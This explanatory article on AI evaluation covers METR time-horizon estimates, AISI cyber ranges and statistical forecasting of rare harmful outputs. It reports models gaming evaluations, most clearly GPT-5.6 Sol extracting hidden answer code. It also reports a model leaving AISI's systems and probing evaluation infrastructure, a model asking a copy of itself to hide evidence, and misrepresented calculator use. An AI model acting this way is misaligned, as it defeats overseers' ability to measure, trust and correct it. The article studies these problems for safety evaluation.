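Based on the April result, AISI judged that Mythos Preview could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself once it had network access. AISI said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

That caution is justified, because a real security team might have noticed the attack at the fifth step and cut off the model's access. The range also doesn't test whether the model can get into the network in the first place. But AISI used a fairly simple harness and capped the tokens, and no human expert helped when the model got stuck. A skilled attacker working with the model could do better than it did alone. The three completions are therefore a lower bound on what the model can do to an undefended network, but are very weak evidence about what it can do to a well-defended one.

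Some evidence comes from real systems. Axios reported that OpenAI's models carried out the July break-in at Hugging Face autonomously. The break-in shows that models can get into a technology company's systems, but a single incident can't show how often they would succeed.

RAND also argues that cyber evaluations should include active defenders. AISI is building ranges with monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, partly because undefended ranges will soon be too easy to be useful for comparing the strongest models. A defended range would also let evaluators measure how often defenders shut out an attacker because of a failed attempt, which determines how much retrying helps.

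Without waiting for those results, AISI advised organisations to install security updates regularly, restrict access, configure their systems securely and keep full logs. Many small firms are about as poorly defended as the range, so its lack of defenders gives them little reason to dismiss the result. All of these measures would be worth taking for such firms even if the model's true success rate were only 7%.

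## GPT-5.6 Sol and the limits of measuring task length

AISI describes the difficulty of its simulated attack by how long a human expert would need to complete it, roughly 20 hours. METR uses the same idea in its general measure of ability, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got estimates ranging from 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the attempts in which the model had cheated.

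### From working time to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest is to identify which of four file names belongs to a shell script (a file of commands), and takes a person about three seconds. One of the longest is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, and takes about eight hours.

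METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person one hour and another person four hours counts as two hours long. Where METR has no usable human time, a researcher or an expert estimates the length. The model attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure.

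Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the curve from educational testing again, with the logarithm of human working time as the difficulty. Going from one hour to two therefore raises the difficulty as much as going from ten to twenty.

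Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks of each of five lengths. A curve with a horizon of 2 hours and a β of 1 fits these invented results almost perfectly:

| Task length | Successes | Success rate on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 19 of 20 | 94% |
| 30 minutes | 16 of 20 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| 32 hours | 1 of 20 | 6% |

The model's 80% horizon is 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so a flatter curve, which has a smaller β, widens the gap. With a β of 0.6, the 80% horizon would be only a tenth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than their 50% horizons. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. The 80% horizon is more relevant for someone who wants to hand over work without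 checking it.

A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks as long as its 50% horizon. According to METR's public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work by itself. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

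### Where the tasks run out

To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR has been running out of such tasks for the strongest models. In January, METR (2026) expanded its set to 228 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those.

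Another invented example shows what happens when the tasks run out. A model succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts at one-hour tasks, and the longest tasks available take eight hours. Its horizon then depends on how many of 20 attempts it completes at eight hours:

| Successes on eight-hour tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 13 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 14 of 20 | 30 hours | 3.5 hours |
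| 16 of 20 | 280 hours | 8 hours |

Four more successes multiply the 50% horizon by about 22. The 80% horizon only triples, because it lies within the range of tasks that the model attempted. The 50% horizon lies beyond that range, so it depends on the slope of the curve. With so few failures, a few attempts can change that slope greatly.

METR had a milder version of this problem with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Its estimate of 12 hours had a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 66 hours, and Lee reports that METR's David Rein warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy". In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally, partly because the human times for many of the longest tasks are guesses. She still took the result as a sign of fast progress. In January, she had forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end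 of the year, and within weeks that seemed much too conservative.

In March, METR (2026) tested how much the estimate depended on its own choices. When it counted all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. The curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten it, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Results on tasks longer than 30 hours would have limited this effect, but there were none.

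Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the horizon to about 7 hours, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning tasks at which Opus 4.6 was unusually good. METR also thinks that about 80% of its researchers' guesses at task length are within a factor of four of the true length, and that the tasks rated longest are probably shorter than their ratings. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, although METR is very unsure of the size of the effect. Most of these alternative estimates stay inside the original interval, so the interval summarizes the evidence better than the 12-hour figure.

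By February, METR (2026) was describing the task set as nearly saturated. In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the tracker, but could estimate the model's time horizon only as "at least 16 hours", and added a notice that all measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The result for Mythos Preview is a lower bound, and would be much the same whether the model's true horizon was 20 hours or 200.

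### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

A model cheats on a test when it meets the scorer's criteria without doing the task. In June, METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
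|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure. The added failures pull the curve down and keep the horizon within the range of the tasks. But this rule treats Sol as unable to do any task on which it cheated, even though it might have completed some of them honestly. The result therefore probably underestimates Sol's ability, though it is a fair measure of how often Sol does what it was asked to do.

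Discarding the attempts would be neutral if Sol cheated equally often on tasks it could and couldn't do. If it cheated mainly when it was stuck, discarding them removes failures and makes the horizon too long. The rule also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work, so the data put practically no upper limit on the horizon.

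Counting cheating as success assumes that Sol can do every task whose scorer it fooled. The curve then barely falls even by the longest tasks, as in the last row of the invented example. The resulting estimate of 270 hours is nine times the length of METR's longest task. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that this is nearly seven working weeks.

METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. The first has the narrowest interval, but that interval covers only chance variation in tasks and attempts. It excludes uncertainty about which rule to use, and the choice of rule changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20. If a developer required stronger safeguards at a horizon of 40 hours, Sol would be below the threshold under the standard rule and above it under the other two.

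The choice of rule seems to have mattered less for an earlier model. Smith's AI-generated news article *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* gives GPT-5.4 a horizon of 5.7 hours if cheating counts as failure and 13 hours if it counts as success. If those figures are right, counting cheating as success slightly more than doubled the horizon. The effect would plausibly grow as models approach the ceiling, where each long task has more influence on the slope.

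METR concluded that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models on software and research tasks, could not fully automate AI research, and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgement on OpenAI's scores from other benchmarks and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion is plausible, but a trend is poor evidence against a sudden jump, and the benchmark scores came from the model's developer. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's report before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

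### What a cheating attempt is evidence of

Sol's cheating is evidence of a real ability. To find a hidden answer, a model has to understand the software around it and notice a weakness in it. For someone worried about hacking or about a model escaping human control, that ability may matter more than the one the task was meant to test. But it doesn't belong in an estimate of how long a programming job the model can do, because finding an answer doesn't show that the model could have worked it out.

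AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that a set-up mistake had made one cyber task impossible to solve honestly, so a pass would have been evidence only of the model's ability to cheat. The model kept looking for a way around the problem, went outside AISI's systems, and triggered a security alert when it tried to get into the evaluation infrastructure. It did no damage.

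Cheating is also evidence of propensity. AISI found that every model it checked had tried to cheat on some of its cyber tasks. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of attempts, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026) gives 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because it may have missed some cases. It saw no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it cheats, and thinks the details of a model's training have a large influence.

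It is less clear how much the rates reflect a model's character. METR believes the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of a task can also affect them. When AISI asked models about their cheating afterwards, the models called it wrong less than half the time and often said it was allowed. AISI accepts that some of these answers may reflect a misunderstanding. But it also saw models consider in their reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then take it, which is hard to explain as confusion about the rules.

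An evaluator can partly separate ability from propensity by running more tests. If the evaluator closes the loophole and the model then completes the task properly, the model already had the ability. If the model stops cheating when the rules are stated more clearly, its earlier attempts were weak evidence that it was willing to break rules. The first test helps in estimating the time horizon, and the second in deciding how closely to supervise the model. Both take time, and an ordinary METR evaluation already takes at least one to two weeks, with people reviewing every attempt that METR's software or staff have flagged.

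METR found Sol's cheating somewhat reassuring. The model misbehaved openly, and OpenAI noticed and shared incidents from its own use of the model. METR takes this as a sign that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies, such as seeking power. METR says it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

The argument is reasonable, but open misbehaviour is the easiest kind to catch, so catching it is only modest evidence that OpenAI would catch subtle misbehaviour. In one of the incidents OpenAI reported, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. Taken to its limit, METR's reasoning would also make both an increase and a decrease in cheating a cause for concern. METR answers that evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell a well-behaved model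 from one that is careful to hide its misbehaviour, and a test shortly before release doesn't provide that access.

### Whether the trend is safer than the numbers

In METR's best-known result, Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They trust this rate more than any single model's horizon, because a set of tasks that is too easy will raise every model's horizon together and leave the growth rate about the same.

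*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a re-analysis by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), supports them. Allowing for uncertainty in the human working times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, whereas a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is more sensitive to the choice of tasks. When METR expanded its task set in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

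Equal proportional increases in human working time may not be equal increases in difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with human working time. The estimated difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means some of the earlier growth on METR's chart required less improvement in ability than the chart suggests.

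Critics also doubt that the hours on the chart correspond to hours of real work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a small, biased sample. METR concedes much of this. Its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and its testers are newcomers to each problem. In one experiment, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to fix problems in METR's own code. If that ratio applied to Sol's 11.3 hours, the horizon would be between about 40 minutes and a little over 2 hours of an insider's time. In January, one of the method's main authors wrote in a note for METR (2026) that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

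OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data like these to argue that METR's chart overstates what AI can do in real research by a large and growing margin.

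Naam is right about the level of the horizon. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's four figures, with the middle of each range as the task length, gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over 2 hours in October. Both are far below 11 hours, although part of the gap may exist because newcomers and insiders take different amounts of time to do the same task. Naam's claim about growth is less secure. On the same rough calculation, the horizon doubled about every five months, only slightly slower than the four months often quoted for METR's chart. Naam's comparison uses the 80% horizon and covers only the short period from June to October.

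On 20 November, METR responded to the shortage of hard tasks with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

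Longer tasks raise the limit on what can be measured, but they make human baselines harder to collect, since paying several experts to spend weeks on each task is slow and expensive. With open-ended tasks, a model can't pass by finding a hidden answer if a person has to judge the result. But the score then depends on who judges it, as it did for the two AI-written research papers that their reviewers rejected.

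## Predicting rare harmful outputs from a small test

METR has trouble finding tasks that the strongest models fail. Evaluators looking for harmful answers have a similar problem, because a well-trained model may give none in an entire test.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a model answers 1,000 test requests and none of the answers is harmful. If its true rate of harmful answers is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. It falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the test is good evidence against higher rates but does not rule out lower ones. At 0.3%, a model that handles a million requests a day would give 3,000 harmful answers a day.

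Dividing 3 by the number of requests gives a quick estimate of this limit. OpenAI gives a matching figure on its alignment blog. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, a behaviour needs a true rate of roughly 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

A failure that occurs on average once in a million requests has a 0.1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000. It has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a million requests and a 95% chance in three million. A developer could run three million test requests, but a person or a program would have to judge every answer. A one-in-a-billion failure would need three billion requests for the same 95% chance.

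### The elicitation probability of a request

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict a model's failures in a large deployment from a test too small to contain any. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic.

The method relies on the fact that language models choose their words partly at random, which means the same request may produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. A request's elicitation probability is the chance that one answer to it shows a specified behaviour. If a model always refuses one request but gives a harmful answer to another once in 1,000 times, their elicitation probabilities are 0 and 0.001. A test that samples one answer to each request will probably record both as safe and miss the risk from the second.

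Jones and colleagues derive three measures of risk from these probabilities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n requests. The behaviour frequency is the share of requests whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer when the model answers each of the n requests once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

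This is the pass@k formula from the network attack, except that each request has its own probability. The three measures can differ widely, as two invented deployments of 1,000 requests show:

| Measure | All 1,000 requests at 0.1% | One request at 63%, the rest at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 0.1% | 63% |
| Behaviour frequency (threshold 50%) | 0% | 0.1% |
| Aggregate risk | 63% | 63% |

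In the second deployment, the developer could remove the whole risk by blocking one request. The first has no particular request to block, so the developer has to change the model.

### Extending the line

To forecast the worst-query risk, Jones and colleagues estimate the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. They call their procedure the Gumbel-tail method. It starts by converting each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

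ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, shows that the largest values from many different distributions tend towards one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores tend towards the shape called the Gumbel distribution. If so, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. For the score Q that one request in n exceeds, that share is 1/n, so:

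log(1/n) = aQ + b

The evaluator finds a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test. Since log(1/n) is −log n, the score for any larger n is:

Q = −(log n + b) / a

(The paper prints log n − b at this step, apparently a sign error.) The slope a is negative, so Q grows with n. The last step converts the score back into a probability, p = e^(−e^(−Q)).

In practice, the line means that −log p shrinks by the same proportion whenever n grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.0001 and one in 1,000 has one above 0.001. Then −log p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a drop of a quarter, and the method takes off another quarter at each further step:

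| One request in | Score ψ | −log p | Elicitation probability p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −2.22 | 9.21 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | −1.93 | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.64 | 5.18 | 0.006 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.36 | 3.89 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.07 | 2.91 | 0.05 |

With the double logarithm, p can approach 1 but never pass it. A simpler forecast that continued p's tenfold growth between the two measurements would give 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for the next three rows, and then 10, which is impossible for a probability.

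In the same example, small probabilities add up. If the line held for all requests, not just the top ones, the average elicitation probability would be about 8 in a million. A test with one answer to each of 1,000 requests would then contain no harmful answers more than 99% of the time. Over 100,000 requests, the aggregate risk would be a little over 50%, even though the worst request would typically produce the harmful answer only about 2% of the time.

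### How well the forecasts did

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 requests meant to draw out a particular piece of information. The researchers then measured how likely four models were to supply it: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku, and the base models Anthropic made them from.

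Sampling millions of answers would have taken too much computation, so in most experiments the researchers chose one sentence containing the information and computed the probability that the model would write exactly that sentence. A single pass through the model gives this probability, however small. They fitted the line to sets of 100 to 1,000 requests, forecast the worst-query risk for 10,000 to 90,000 other requests, and compared the forecast with the true maximum.

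When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the set-ups, 72% were. As a baseline they used a log-normal forecast, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was ten times too high or too low:

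| What they forecast | Mean error, Gumbel-tail | Mean error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk (from 1,000 requests) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, which seems high when 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The typical miss fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 test requests to about 22 with 1,000, while the baseline hardly improved. With 100 requests, the typical miss was no better than the baseline's at the smallest deployment size.

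The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases and the log-normal method in 72%. Jones and colleagues say that an unbiased method would underestimate it half the time. The benchmark for the Gumbel-tail method should arguably be higher, because the largest of n values exceeds the one-in-n level about 63% of the time. By either benchmark, the Gumbel-tail method leans towards overestimates, which are safer than underestimates when a developer is deciding whether to release a model.

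Forecasting one exact sentence is somewhat artificial, since a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full answers to each of 10,000 requests from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The method's mean error for worst-query risk was 0.17, a factor of about 1.5, while assuming that the highest probability in the test would also be the highest in deployment gave an error of 0.47. When no test request had an elicitation probability above 50% but a deployment request did, the method predicted this 75% of the time. These forecasts were also easier than those for exact sentences, because the probabilities were much larger and the deployments had at most 10,000 requests.

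The method worked for unprompted misbehaviour too. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company uses to adapt a model to a job. They gave the model these prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The mean error on single questions was 0.06, compared with 0.12 for the baseline, but the two methods were about equal on groups of ten questions. A model's choice between two written options is weak evidence of what it would do as an agent.

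All of these Claude models date from 2024, and the largest deployment in the tests had 500,000 requests, while popular models handle billions a day. Going from 1,000 requests to a billion takes six tenfold steps, twice as many as Jones and colleagues tested for worst-query risk, although they argue that reaching billions requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale.

The method also relies on very little data. The ten highest of 1,000 scores cover only the range from one request in 100 to one in 1,000. If the 1-in-1,000 probability in the invented example were 0.002 instead of 0.001, the forecast for 100,000 requests would rise from 0.02 to 0.06. Fitting ten points reduces the effect of any one of them, but it can't account for kinds of requests that the test never included. If one request in 50,000 uses an unusual trick that nearly always works, a sample of 1,000 will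 probably contain none, and the fitted line won't reflect that risk.

### Requests from real users

The forecasts also assume that test requests come from the same distribution as real ones. Jones and colleagues guaranteed this by drawing both from one large pool. A developer can't do that before release, because nobody has used the new model yet.

The closest substitute is recent traffic from an older model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses it. The researchers take a de-identified ChatGPT conversation up to a user's message, have the new model write the next reply, and use another model to check that reply for misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series and compared the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the rates they later found in real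 use.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. For behaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, it was no better overall than assuming that every rate would match the previous model's.

The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of this error to differences between the simulated and real software. They estimate that, with a perfect simulation, the change in users' requests would have caused errors of at most about 2.5-fold.

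This gives some support to the assumption that test and use are alike, at least for ordinary users and successive versions of one product. Even old conversations were somewhat useful. Predictions based on public chats from 2023 and 2024 were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent traffic. But a model with new abilities may attract new kinds of requests, and Williams and colleagues warn against applying their results in that case.

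However, OpenAI does not expect the simulation to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have only a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the bias. Another option would be to measure elicitation probabilities on real conversations and extrapolate from them, which would combine OpenAI's realistic requests with Anthropic's ability to estimate rarer behaviours.

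A method that ignores real traffic can reach rare events with few answers, but its probabilities apply only to the kind of prompts it generates. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, generate prompts from random numbers and look for extremely long or repetitive answers. They keep the prompts with the most severe results, create variations that are at least as bad, and repeat. If each round keeps the worst tenth, three rounds reach the worst one in a thousand. They estimated the probability of severe cases from as few as 200 answers, including for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without access to the models' internals.

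The estimates changed substantially when the researchers generated the prompts differently, so Eshra and colleagues present them as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as rates to expect in use. The method also needs a behaviour that varies by degree. An answer that is slightly too long can guide the rest of the search, but breaking into a website gives no such guidance because an agent either does it or doesn't.

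### Rewording and determined attackers

Attackers violate the assumption more seriously because they learn from refusals. The requests in Jones and colleagues' tests were independent attempts, but a real attacker who is refused will change the wording, look up a known trick, or split the question into harmless-looking parts. The attacker's thousandth attempt may therefore be far more effective than one picked at random from the first thousand.

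In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model reword 309 harmful questions 25 times each while keeping the meaning, and estimated how often small open models would answer each version harmfully. Even without an attacker, rewording often changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. For one question, Llama-3.1-8B's probability of answering harmfully rose from about one in ten million to 28%.

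They also asked five small models 313 harmful questions without any tricks. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per question, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions and Qwen to 64%, so the single-answer test had underestimated the risk and shown no difference between the two models.

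Sampling 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sample from this altered model, and correct for the alteration. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to write each of them. Each counts as a thousandth of an answer, so the estimated probability is 0.1 in 500, or 0.02%. A direct sample of 500 answers from the original model would contain no harmful answers about 90% of the time.

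In Angell and colleagues' tests, their estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Their method could replace Jones and colleagues' exact-sentence shortcut, which Angell and colleagues criticise as a handcrafted proxy. But it requires access to the model's weights, depends on another model to judge harm, and has been tested only on small models that don't reason before answering. Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst risk on new questions, with good results. This test was easier than Anthropic's because the new set of questions was little more than twice the size of the old one.

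*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies a related idea to questions instead of answers. Its program learns which questions a model tends to get wrong, tests those more often, and corrects for the resulting bias. It estimates failure rates between 0.01% and 0.1% with a standard error of about 1% of the rate. Ordinary random testing would need 10 million to 100 million questions for the same precision. Among models that all scored above 99.9%, failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4.

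### Finding realistic examples

To fix a model's misbehaviour, developers need examples of it, preferably ones that users would actually encounter. A forecast that the model will misbehave once in 100,000 answers does not provide any. Forcing a model to misbehave is fairly easy, but the result may look nothing like the failures that occur in normal use.

*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a November study led by researchers at the lab Transluce, measures how well existing methods find realistic examples. The researchers sampled one billion short answers from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, with 50 million answers to each of 20 ordinary prompts. They used a simple text search to label each answer for seven behaviours, such as swearing or switching to Chinese. They then chose 21 tasks in which the behaviour occurs at a rate between one in 100,000 answers and one in ten.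 Because they had real examples of every behaviour, they could check whether a method's examples resembled them.

A method has to produce the behaviour in at least 10% of its answers, using no more than twice the normal compute per answer. Xun and colleagues then score its coverage (whether it could produce the full range of genuine examples) and its realism (whether the original model could plausibly have written what it produces). Both scores are KL divergences, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, so 0 is perfect.

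No method was faithful while using little compute. Telling the model to misbehave or altering its internal activity took little compute, but these methods hardly improved after about 100,000 uses of the model. Further training on genuine examples became the better approach after about a million uses, most of which were needed to find the examples.

In one task, the model was asked to explain an idiom, and the rare behaviour was swearing, which normally occurred in about one in 18,000 answers. The trained version wrote a plausible explanation containing a swear word and had a coverage score of 3.1. The best prompt produced an odd, abusive reply and scored 25.1, while altering the model's internal activity produced gibberish and scored 50, the worst possible. A score of 3.1 means that the method is about 20 times less likely than the true distribution to produce a typical genuine example. At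 25.1, it is tens of billions of times less likely. But building the trained version took 3.7 million uses of the model, and the same number of ordinary requests would have produced about 200 genuine examples.

Xun and colleagues found similar problems in a few tests on models with about 30 billion parameters. Every method also did worse on two behaviours, encouraging suicide and claiming to have a body, that only another model could recognise. Encouraging suicide was so hard to bring out that a direct instruction never met the 10% requirement. Some of the difficulty came from longer answers, because small differences accumulate with every word. A method that does badly on these tasks might still do well on another behaviour, but most of the tasks were simpler than the failures that worry safety researchers.

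The results also give reason for caution about importance sampling. Xun and colleagues found that methods with less realistic examples were less accurate at estimating how often a behaviour occurs, and that altering internal activity, the technique Angell and colleagues rely on, did poorly on several behaviours. Blending the altered model with the original, as Angell and colleagues do, improved the scores but did not solve the problem. Angell and colleagues' estimates agreed with direct sampling on the questions they checked. A developer using the method for a new behaviour should repeat that check where the behaviour is common enough to measure with both methods.

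### Using a forecast

A developer can act on these forecasts despite their errors, provided it leaves a margin. If the acceptable rate of harmful answers is one in 10 million and the forecast is one in 20 million, a tenfold underestimate would mean the true rate is five times the limit, so the developer should strengthen its safeguards or test more before release. A forecast of one in 10 billion would be reassuring about ordinary users, but much less so about attackers. Tests by specialists who try to break the safeguards give better evidence about attackers.

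Jones and colleagues also suggest continuing to forecast after release. The developer would track the highest elicitation probabilities in live traffic, refit the line as requests arrive, and estimate how much longer the model can run before a serious failure becomes likely. This would reduce the problem of unrepresentative test requests and provide far more data for the fit. However, the developer would have to estimate elicitation probabilities for private conversations on a large scale, and a warning would come in time only if the probabilities rose gradually. The trend would give no warning of a trick that works on an attacker's first attempt.

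## A laboratory trial of AI help for novice biologists

A forecast of rare outputs estimates how often a model will give dangerous information, but not what a person could do with it. A beginner may not know what to ask, whether to believe the answer, or how to use it in a laboratory, and might do just as well with a search engine. Risk assessors therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have.

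The most reliable way to test whether AI helps is a randomized trial. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, so the groups should be similar in talent, motivation and experience. If one group does better by more than luck would explain, AI is probably the reason. Comparing people who choose to use AI with people who don't would be less convincing, because the groups may differ in other ways.

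*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help for novices in a biology laboratory. Earlier hands-on trials had at most ten participants or were short. In the new trial, 5.2% of novices with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

### How the trial worked

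Active Site, a non-profit that measures AI's abilities in biology, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 adults from the Boston area through universities, social media and community events. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods, and 81% were undergraduates. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models. A computer program then assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group.

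Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The AI group had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The internet group had search engines, videos and textbooks, but the researchers blocked its access to AI. Participants received no laboratory instruction apart from safety training. They knew the goal of each task and had to work out the rest themselves.

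The trial had five tasks: measuring tiny volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus formed the core series, a safe stand-in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

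The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct.

### Four completions against five

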